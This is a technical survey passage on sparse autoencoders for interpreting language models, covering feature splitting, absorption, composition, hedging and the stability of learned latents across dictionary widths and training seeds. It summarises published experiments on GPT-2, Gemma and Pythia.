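Training can also split a concept where the data contain no finer categories. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, drew points in 100 dimensions from two equally likely clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2. Each cluster had random noise with a variance of one in every direction. One can tell which cluster a point came from more than 95% of the time. The ideal dictionary would seem to have two latents, one for each cluster, and SAEs with only two latents found roughly this solution for penalties between about 1 and 3.

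The researchers then built a dictionary of 1,000 latents without training it. They drew each encoder vector at random from the same two clusters, rescaled it, and used its direction for the decoder. They gave all the latents the same threshold. With a suitable scale for each penalty, this random dictionary had a lower total loss than the best two-latent dictionary of the ideal form. They estimated the loss for unlimited data, so overfitting to a small sample cannot explain the result. When they trained SAEs with many latents, those SAEs also used many of them.

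This happens because most of what an SAE has to reconstruct here is noise. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which 4 comes from the cluster centre and 100 from the noise. The two-latent dictionary can reconstruct only the component along $\mu$, where the average squared value is 5, so it leaves an error of at least 99. Extra latents reduce that error by fitting noise, but a later component that used only the cluster would not benefit from them. Activations in a real network are unlikely to be this noisy in every direction, so the example shows that such splitting is possible but not how common it is.

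Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". One binary attribute of these sentences is whether the name to predict comes first or second. They trained SAEs on one attention head's queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the head takes information from. These SAEs divided the binary attribute among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same name order. These sets mostly did not overlap, and none of them had a clear meaning.

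Two vectors, one for each name order, seem to be enough to explain the model's behaviour. The researchers computed each vector by averaging the activations over all sentences with that order and subtracting the overall mean. They then exchanged one vector for the other in the parts of the network that handle this task. More than 80% of the time, the model made the same prediction as it did with activations from a sentence with the opposite order. Dividing the attribute into ten latents would therefore explain little more, although the study did not swap the ten latents for one another to test directly whether they play the same role.

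SAEs trained from other seeds or on other sentences learned similar latents more often than expected by chance. The split therefore probably reflects some regularity in the activations, but a regularity can recur in every training run without affecting the head's output.

The same SAEs missed distinctions that do affect the model's output. The head's queries carry information about both names, and removing either kind changes the model's preference between the names by about the same amount. The SAEs had a latent for nearly every name that could be the answer, but never more than 22 for the 216 names that could be the repeated one, even with 8,192 latents available. The vectors for the repeated names are slightly shorter, and when the researchers shrank the vectors for the answer names, the SAEs found more of the repeated ones. Whether a concept got its own latent therefore depended more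 on the length of its vector, which affects the reconstruction error, than on its importance to the output.

### Combining independent properties

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular unit vectors. Every input has one colour and one shape, so the activation vector for a blue square is $c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$. One dictionary has a latent for each colour and each shape. Another has a latent for each combination, and its latent for blue squares writes the unit vector $(c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$ at a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

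| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | Sum of activations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the one with combined latents has the lower penalty. It also uses one fewer active latent, so a TopK SAE could use another latent to describe something else. The advantage grows with the number of properties. With five properties of three values each, the dictionary of separate latents has 15 latents, and their activations sum to 5 on each input. The combined dictionary has 243 latents, but only one is active, with an activation of 2.24.

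Dorrell derives a test that shows how training could move from one dictionary to the other. If the penalty is $2\lambda$ times the sum of activations, a new latent can lower the loss whenever the error vector for some input is longer than $\lambda$. With the SAE's offsets set to zero for simplicity, the penalty shrinks each active latent in the six-latent dictionary from 1 to $1 - \lambda$. This leaves an error of $\lambda$ in each of two perpendicular directions, so the error vector has length $1.41\lambda$ and a latent for "blue square" would lower the loss. With the same offsets, the error in the nine-latent dictionary has length exactly $\lambda$, so further latents would not lower the loss by this test.

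Training does not always reach the combined dictionary. That dictionary needs three more latents, which might lower the loss more if they represented something else. Dorrell also shows that once training has found latents for sparse, independent features, no small adjustment among them lowers the loss. Till (2024), whom Dorrell cites, argues that an SAE should encode combinations when it has enough latents. Composition is therefore mainly a risk in wide dictionaries. A possible real example is a latent for Einstein. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which broke this latent down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

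Combined latents are harder to recognise as artefacts than split ones. Even if the network processes colour and shape separately, swapping "blue square" for "blue circle" changes the output because it changes the shape, so the two latents are not role-equivalent. Ablating either one also has an effect. But the network does not use a concept of blue squares as such, and the six colour and shape concepts already explain how the nine latents differ.

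### What the loss gains from absorption

Colour and shape vary independently, but other properties form hierarchies. Every token "short" starts with S, but many tokens that start with S are not "short". Let $p$ be a unit direction for "starts with S" (the parent) and $c$ a perpendicular unit direction for the word "short" (the child). The activation vector is $p + c$ for "short" and $p$ for other tokens that start with S.

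With one latent for each direction, both latents fire on "short" and their activations sum to 2. Alternatively, the child latent can write $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ at a strength of 1.41 while the parent latent stays off, and the reconstruction is still exact. The parent latent still fires at a strength of 1 on every other word that starts with S. The dictionary now has a latent that appears to mean "starts with S" but does not fire on "short".

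Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show that training can approach this solution gradually. They consider a series of dictionaries in which a number $\delta$ runs from 0, for no absorption, to 1, for full absorption. The parent latent's encoder reads along $p - \delta c$, so the child's presence suppresses it, and the child latent writes along $c + \delta p$. Every dictionary in the series reconstructs the inputs exactly. If decoder directions have length one, the activations on "short" sum to

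$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. The published proof does not fix the length of the decoder directions, so its sum falls from 2 to 1, but the conclusion is the same. Any increase in absorption lowers the loss.

The researchers confirmed this with a small SAE that had four latents for four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature (the child), present on 5% of inputs, occurred only together with another (the parent), present on 25%. Using separate latents for these two features gives an average penalty of 0.30, and absorption reduces it to 0.27. The SAE learned a parent latent that fired only when the child was absent and a child latent that wrote both features' directions. It had a latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents did not cause the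 absorption.

Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied, the parent latent's activation on inputs that also contained the child was only 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it fell to zero when the parent was somewhat weaker. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's activation on inputs with both fell only to 0.67. A TopK-style SAE in a slightly larger experiment also showed absorption, although its loss does not penalize the sum of activations. Absorption lets this SAE reconstruct more with a fixed number of active latents.

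### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a concept whose correct cases are known, the first letter of a token. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property from the activation vector. They then compared each probe with the closest latent in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

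No SAE classified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. In SAEs with many active latents per token, the letter latents caught most cases but also fired on tokens that start with other letters.

One of the misses shows absorption in detail. In an SAE for the model's fourth layer, one latent fired on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main S latent's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction.

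The researchers then tested which latents affected the answer by measuring the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this measure by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect near 0.5. When they first removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating what remained had no significant effect. So the latent affected this task through the part that encodes the first letter.

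There is good evidence here that the dictionary makes a distinction the network does not. The same probe direction identifies S in "short" and in other words, and the model uses that direction to name the letter. The category "starts with S, except for *short*" comes from one latent's activation rule. The "short" latent may still reflect a real concept, since the experiment tested only its effect on spelling.

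Chanin and colleagues measured how often absorption happens. For each letter, they collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main letter latents fired. They counted a token as a case of absorption if another latent met both conditions: it had by far the largest causal effect on the answer, and it was slightly aligned with the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. It was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active latents. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

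The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, since it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also covers only Gemma's first 18 layers, because in later layers the model has moved the letter information to another token. However, first letters form an unusually strict hierarchy, because a token's spelling never varies. Concepts that imply one another only most of the time should show weaker absorption, as the small SAE did.

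The researchers also tried to change which letter the model named by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. The edits worked better with the narrower SAEs. Even with the best SAEs, the edits completely changed the model's answer for some tokens and had no effect for others.

The experiments also showed an ordinary split, in which one SAE had a latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Together the two latents identified the letter clearly better than either did alone. Chanin and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because both latents are easy to find and either the pair or a single latent may be useful, depending on the purpose. They object to absorption because its exceptions look arbitrary and the latent's label gives no sign of them.

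### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Too few latents cause a different distortion. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors. A fifth of the tokens about dogs concern labradors, and these add a unit direction $l$, perpendicular to the dog direction $g$. If the dog latent writes only $g$, the squared error is 1 on labradors and 0 on other dogs, an average of 0.20. If it writes $g + 0.2\,l$ every time it fires, the average is

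$$0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16.$$

The sum of activations rises by only 2%. Training therefore mixes some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, which then outputs a little of it for every poodle. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging*. Dorrell derives the general result that if "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, an optimal dictionary without a labrador latent must include some of the labrador direction in its dog latent.

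In hedging, the latent for a general concept, such as dogs, also takes in part of a more specific one, such as labradors. Adding a labrador latent removes the reason for hedging but makes absorption possible, where the labrador latent takes in the general dog concept. A researcher who wants to remove only what the model represents about dogs in general may therefore find that no dictionary width has a clean latent for this. Ablating the dog latent in a narrow dictionary also removes some information about labradors, while ablating it in a wide one leaves the dog direction in place whenever the text is about a labrador.

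### Why nested latents are unstable

Dorrell explains splitting and absorption with a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. For two latents A and B, let $z_B$ be B's activation, $m_B$ its average, and $\theta$ the angle between their decoder directions. If both latents are sometimes off, then $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range that

$$\frac{z_B - m_B}{m_B}$$

covers on inputs where A is off. The same must hold with A and B exchanged. If the condition fails, some small change to the dictionary lowers the loss.

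Let A be "dog" and B be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the expression equals $-1$ on those inputs. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which means both latents write the same direction. A dictionary therefore cannot keep separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" if "labrador" fires only when "dog" does.

Absorption avoids the problem by turning "dog" into "dog other than a labrador". Suppose this new latent is on for 20% of inputs and the labrador latent for 5%, always at a strength of one. The expression for the new latent ranges from $-1$ to 4 while "labrador" is off, and the expression for "labrador" ranges from $-1$ to 19 while the new latent is off. Both ranges include every possible value of $-\cos\theta$, so the pair is stable whatever directions the two latents have. Splitting "dog" into one latent per breed works for the same reason, since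 breeds also exclude one another. In Dorrell's account, absorption is a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

Dorrell checked nearly 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small and found none that broke the condition. GPT-2 may still have hierarchical concepts, because the loss would remove strictly nested latents even if the network's own concepts were nested.

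The result also depends on the text. The SAE was trained on mostly English web pages, and the condition failed for some pairs when Dorrell applied it to French or German Wikipedia or to computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords fired whenever a latent for words like "as" did. The dictionary was no longer optimal for such text, even though the network was the same. An SAE trained on French would presumably divide these cases differently.

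With enough latents, splitting can continue until nearly every input has its own latent. If two latents are active on an input, a single latent that points at the activation vector reconstructs it equally well with a smaller penalty. Only inputs that lie in the same direction from the SAE's offset can share a latent without loss. Real SAEs may stop splitting earlier, because their encoders can compute only some of the activation patterns that Dorrell's analysis allows. But the analysis gives no reason to expect splitting to stop once the dictionary is wide enough to match the network's concepts.

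### When one general latent replaces several specific ones

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when the loss favours a coarser dictionary. In its model, a parent concept such as fruit has a unit direction $v$, and each child, such as apple or pear, has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. The vectors $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, and $\alpha$ measures how much the children differ. When $k$ children are present at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions. The loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, however strongly it activates.

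Using a latent for each child gives no error and a penalty of $\lambda k$. Using a single parent latent gives an error of $\alpha^2 k$ and a penalty of $\lambda$. The parent latent is cheaper if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.50 with two children present and about 0.31 with five. With only one child present, using the parent latent never gives a lower loss, because it leaves an error without reducing the penalty.

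Zhang and colleagues call the outcome above this threshold "absorption", which is almost the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues mean by the term. In *HiPACE*, a general direction replaces the children, which makes the dictionary coarser. In the first-letter experiments, specific latents take over some of the parent's cases, which leaves unexplained gaps in the parent latent. Zhang and colleagues note this difference and say that their theorem does not predict those gaps.

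The threshold comes from comparing only two strategies. A wide dictionary could also have a latent for "apple and pear together", which would reconstruct that input exactly for a penalty of $\lambda$, doing better than either strategy. With eight kinds of fruit, covering every pair would take 28 such latents. The theorem therefore applies to dictionaries that are too small to include latents for combinations.

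The calculation holds up within its assumptions. Direct comparisons of the two costs in 30 simulated settings agreed with the formula to within 15%, and trained TopK SAEs switched strategies at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Evidence from language models is weaker. For a test on Pythia-160m, a small language model, the researchers committed in advance to a measure based on which latents fire and predicted a correlation of $-0.6$ or stronger. They found $+0.41$, which they traced to differences in family size.

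They then developed a new measure, which compares how closely decoder directions match the parent and the children in word families from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. On families they had not used to develop the measure, the correlation was negative, as predicted, at $-0.61$ in layer 6 and $-0.91$ in layer 11. Random groupings of words did not reproduce this result. Testing on new families makes the result more credible, but it still comes from one model and one set of SAEs.

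An intervention on the same model gives more direct evidence of how finely features divide concepts. Adding a parent direction in layer 6 raised the model's preference for the parent category by a median of 0.0523, and adding a child direction raised it by the same amount. One would expect the child direction to raise it, since any kind of fruit should make "fruit" more likely. The two directions might have had different effects on an output that distinguishes apples from pears.

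### Error or efficient description

One can defend narrow latents as a compact way to describe activations. Calling an animal a labrador already implies that it is a dog, and an absorbed latent leaves out the same kind of redundant information. Makelov and colleagues similarly consider the division of name order into ten latents counterintuitive but not necessarily a failure, because this binary attribute may not belong to the best sparse description of the model's internal states.

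This defence is strongest for absorption and weaker for composition. Identifying one of nine colour-shape combinations takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, the same as identifying one of three colours and one of three shapes separately ($2\log_2 3$). The combined dictionary has a lower penalty, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits needed. It also stores nine directions instead of six and obscures what all the blue inputs have in common.

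Chanin and colleagues instead treat a latent as interpretable only if it behaves as it appears to when someone inspects the inputs on which it fires. By that standard, an absorbed latent is defective even if it is efficient. They warn that the cases it misses matter most when the concept is something like bias or deceptive behaviour. They also expect that explaining a behaviour may take many more latents than the labels suggest. Designs such as Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries inside larger ones, are meant to keep general latents intact.

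Both standards can be reasonable, since one is about describing activations and the other is about how people use that description, but neither shows which distinctions the network makes. A model that has to reproduce text needs to distinguish "l" from "L", so the split between those latents probably matches a difference in how the model processes the two letters. No similar need explains the ten latents for name order. The same loss can produce both kinds of split, and researchers can tell them apart by changing one latent into the other and checking whether this affects the later layers.

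## Whether dictionaries of different sizes and seeds agree

Before intervening on a network, a researcher can train a second dictionary on the same activations and compare it with the first. The network is already trained, so a dictionary's width and seed cannot affect which features the network has. A latent that captures one of those features should therefore reappear in dictionaries with other widths and seeds. A latent that appears in only one dictionary may be a product of that dictionary's settings.

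Comparing SAEs can be misleading about which distinctions the network uses. An SAE can miss something the network uses, as the SAEs for GPT-2 small missed most of the repeated names. Two SAEs can also agree on a distinction the network does not use, because both were trained with the same loss.

### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no alternative versions), complete (it includes every feature needed to describe the network's activity) and atomic (its units do not break down into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues had suggested that a sufficiently wide SAE might find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues tested that idea with two methods, one for completeness and one for atomicity.

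### Stitching two dictionaries together

The first method, SAE stitching, builds a hybrid from a narrow SAE and a wide one. If the hybrid keeps a set $S$ of latents from the narrow SAE and takes a set $T$ from the wide one, its reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{j \in T} f'_j(x)\,d'_j.$$

Here $f'$ and $d'$ are the wide SAE's activations and decoder directions, and $b$ is the average of the two SAEs' offsets, weighted by how many latents each contributes. Every latent keeps its own encoder, so it fires on the same inputs as before.

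The simplest experiment adds one latent from the wide SAE to the complete narrow SAE. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies information the narrow SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrow SAE already had a latent that adds much the same thing to the reconstruction, and the combined SAE now adds it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent.

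Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers classified each latent in the wide SAE by the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the narrow SAE. In GPT-2 small, latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error when added, so they treated those as novel and the rest as reconstruction latents. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, they set the threshold at 0.4. They chose both values after exploring the data. A latent with a highest similarity of 0.55 would count as novel in GPT-2 but not in Gemma, so the number of novel latents depends partly on the choice of threshold.

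The researchers then turn the narrow SAE into the wide one in two steps. First they add the novel latents one at a time, which lowers the error and raises L0. Next they link each reconstruction latent to every narrow latent whose similarity to it exceeds the threshold. The links form groups, such as one narrow latent and the two wide latents it split into. In each group, they replace the narrow latents with the wide ones, which on average lowers both the error and L0. They make four such transitions, from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288.

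One novel latent in the SAE with 1,536 latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterparts in the SAE with 768 latents have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the wider SAE's error is 0.29 higher than on other inputs, while the narrower SAE's error is 0.59 higher. The narrower SAE therefore reconstructs the text this latent fires on especially poorly. Leask and colleagues found the same pattern on average across 657 of the 1,536 latents, all with low similarity to every latent in the narrower SAE.

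This is good evidence that the narrower SAEs describe the activations incompletely, but weaker evidence about the network's concepts, because a novel latent may describe variation that later layers don't use. Swapping groups of latents this way also differs from the swap that defines role-equivalence, because it measures reconstruction error and not the effect on the network's output.

A wider SAE misses less information, but its latents may be less atomic. Some latents in the wider SAEs were similar to several latents in the narrower ones, as one would expect if the loss had led to "blue" and "square" being combined into a single "blue square" latent.

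### Breaking latents into parts

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, SAEs that reconstruct another SAE's decoder directions instead of a network's activations. They trained one on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four to reconstruct each direction, so each meta-latent contributes to about 85 of the original latents on average.

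The Einstein latent has parts for famous people, space and astronomy, and electricity, as well as the German, scientific and capital-E parts already mentioned. The Android latent breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

The researchers checked whether these decompositions made sense by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and having it pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by guessing. However, the four wrong options described random latents, so the general topic would often be enough to identify the right one, and the test was easier than telling apart similar latents, such as those for Einstein and another physicist.

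The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. The meta-latents are therefore unlikely to be unique to the meta-SAE.

Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in wide SAEs are often not atomic. This is a reasonable conclusion about the geometry of decoder directions, but it does not show that the network lacks a concept of Einstein.

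One reason is that the decomposition leaves a lot out, since the meta-SAE explains only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. For a direction of length one, that is roughly a reconstructed part of length 0.74 and a perpendicular remainder of length 0.67. The remainder could be error, or it could be what is specific to Einstein. The chemist Manfred Eigen was also a famous German scientist whose name starts with E, and a network that stores different facts about the two men must have some way to distinguish them.

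Even a perfect decomposition would not show how the network uses the parts. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of perpendicular unit directions for "German", "physicist" and "famous". A later neuron adds the amounts along all three, subtracts 2.5, and sets negative results to zero. It outputs 0.5 when all three properties are present and 0 when only two are, so the network has a component that responds to the full combination. If later components instead used each direction separately, the combined latent would just group three separate concepts. A meta-SAE would give the same decomposition in both cases, because its only inputs are the directions.

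The parts also come from another SAE, whose width the researchers again choose. A wider meta-SAE might divide "scientists" into physicists and chemists. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not identify canonical units and are unsure whether such units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They recommend trying several widths and using the one that suits the task.

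### Features that persist as dictionaries grow

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best evidence on the other side in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis and that each input uses only a few concept directions, which they call atoms. They prove that, under further conditions, wider SAEs recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common in the training data.

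Their informal example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and could save effort by using a single word, "sidewalk-tree", for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word that cancels the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" can describe both cases without a cancelling word. The argument works only if trees and sidewalks sometimes occur apart, and the proof likewise requires each feature to occur without the other on some inputs. A second proof extends the result to hierarchies, where "labrador" never occurs without "dog".

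Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two large embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26 to 59% of latents matched. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the match rate was mostly 0% and never more than 15%.

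They also examined three hierarchies: word prefixes, places and biological species. At every level in all three, the SAEs that recovered the categories best had about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. In some cases a parent category became harder to find as SAE width increased, then easier again at even larger widths. So a general latent that splits or develops gaps at one width may return at a larger one.

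This qualifies the finding that absorption is more common in wider SAEs. The theory covers only reconstruction error, with a limit on how many latents can be active. If the limit leaves room for both "dog" and "labrador", keeping both carries no penalty. A penalty on the sum of activations, or a tighter limit, restores the incentive to merge them. Peng and colleagues stress that the limit has to suit the data.

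The results show less about narrow features. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, while the widest SAE has 131,072, so the persistence result covers the relatively common features that a small dictionary finds first and excludes most of the specific latents in the widest dictionary. It is also unclear how far results for embeddings of whole texts carry over to the residual stream of a model that predicts the next token. Still, some features persist across widths despite splitting.

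### Training again from another seed

Latents have no natural order, so comparing two training runs starts with pairing the latents of one run with those of the other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired the encoder vectors and the decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

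The researchers first compared two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160m. Both saw the same text in the same order, and only the seed differed. They shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia-160m, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the researchers added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

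Latents without a counterpart were often easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. So a clear, narrow label is poor evidence that another training run would produce the same latent.

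How much SAEs agree depends heavily on how researchers train and compare them. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs and in those with more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of narrower ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had found that they shared over 90% of their latents. Agreement also means less if the dictionaries start from the same seed. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, which may have inflated a published match between SAEs for adjacent layers.

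Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They report an average correlation of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK SAEs for language models and argue that researchers should make consistency a priority. The two results differ less than they seem to, because an average can be high while many latents lack a good match. If 70% of latents matched at 0.95 and 30% at 0.45, the average would be 0.80.

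### What the unstable latents do

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured each latent's stability separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable.

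They repeated the measurement with other SAE designs on the same layer:

| Design | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The network was the same each time, so the stable share cannot be a count of the network's own features. In these three cases, the more reproducible designs also gave less accurate reconstructions. With longer training, the unstable share in TopK SAEs fell at first and then stayed near 8%, even after ten billion tokens.

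The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone 88% of the time.

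To measure these latents' effects, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of them from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the unstable latents' weaker activity. Removing the unstable latents still changed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions only slightly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

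Unstable latents therefore seem to matter little on average. But the experiment measured average loss over general text, and a latent that fires on one token in 500 could be important for a few predictions without changing that average much. Determining whether a particular unstable latent matters would require testing it on the inputs where it fires, for instance by comparing the effects of ablations across seeds.

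A control experiment supports using stability across seeds as evidence. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, though latents could still receive high scores for their descriptions. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one more reliably than the description scores did.

### What changes with less data

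An SAE can also reconstruct activations well long before its latents settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They kept the number of training steps the same. For Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction with the smaller amounts of data was already close to the reference. Agreement between the latents was much lower, by the same standard that Paulo and Belrose used:

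| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings match a latent to the same counterpart, however weak the similarity. "Shared" also requires a similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

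A latent and its partner can respond to different kinds of text. In one ReLU example with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent in the 5-million-token SAE responded to medical words, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have identical positions in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the runs had different seeds, so they probably started from the same weights. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the shared starting weights, and changing the seed as well could reduce it.

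The study shows that an SAE can reconstruct well without having found a reproducible set of latents. It does not show how much data would be enough to find one, because the reference SAE is only another training run. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on all the data and on a random fraction of it will converge on the same latents if four conditions hold. Both runs must have the same objective, their samples must be large enough to represent it, training must find the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. More data can help with sampling and training but cannot make the solution unique.

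### When a sparse description is unique

A model is identifiable if only one version of it could have produced the data, ignoring differences that do not matter, such as the order of the concepts. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, derive a classical result of this kind for sparse dictionaries. It assumes that each activation vector is an exact sum of at most $s$ directions from the dictionary, and that every combination of $s$ directions occurs, with freely varying strengths. The dictionary is then unique, up to the order and scale of its directions, if

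$$\text{spark}(D) > 2s.$$

The spark of a dictionary $D$ is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than $2s$, each vector has at most one description with $s$ or fewer non-zero entries. If two different lists $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $s$ non-zero entries, gave the same vector, then $D(z - z') = 0$. Since $z - z'$ has at most $2s$ non-zero entries, $2s$ or fewer directions would be linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than $2s$.

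A dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" shows how this can fail. The third direction is a weighted sum of the first two, so a blue square can be described either by the combined latent or by the two separate ones. This dictionary has a spark of at most 3, but the condition requires a spark above 4 if two latents can be active at once. Any dictionary that contains two latents and their combination fails the condition in the same way when two or more latents can be active.

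The condition also limits how many latents can be active. In a space with $n$ dimensions, any $n + 1$ directions are linearly dependent, so the spark cannot exceed $n + 1$. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m, whose activation vectors have 512 entries. The share of latents that reappeared in all three seeds was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. With 256 active latents, uniqueness would require a spark of 513, the highest possible. The drop fits the theory, but training also seems to have gone badly, since only 21% of the latents fired often enough to count as live. Even among those, only about 16% were stable.

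Researchers cannot practically check whether a trained SAE with a large dictionary meets the condition, because computing the spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes. They can check substitute conditions, such as whether any two directions are too similar, but according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that make the solution unique. The same paper notes that an SAE's simple encoder may be unable to find the right sparse description even when the dictionary is correct. Two runs could therefore disagree even if a unique answer exists.

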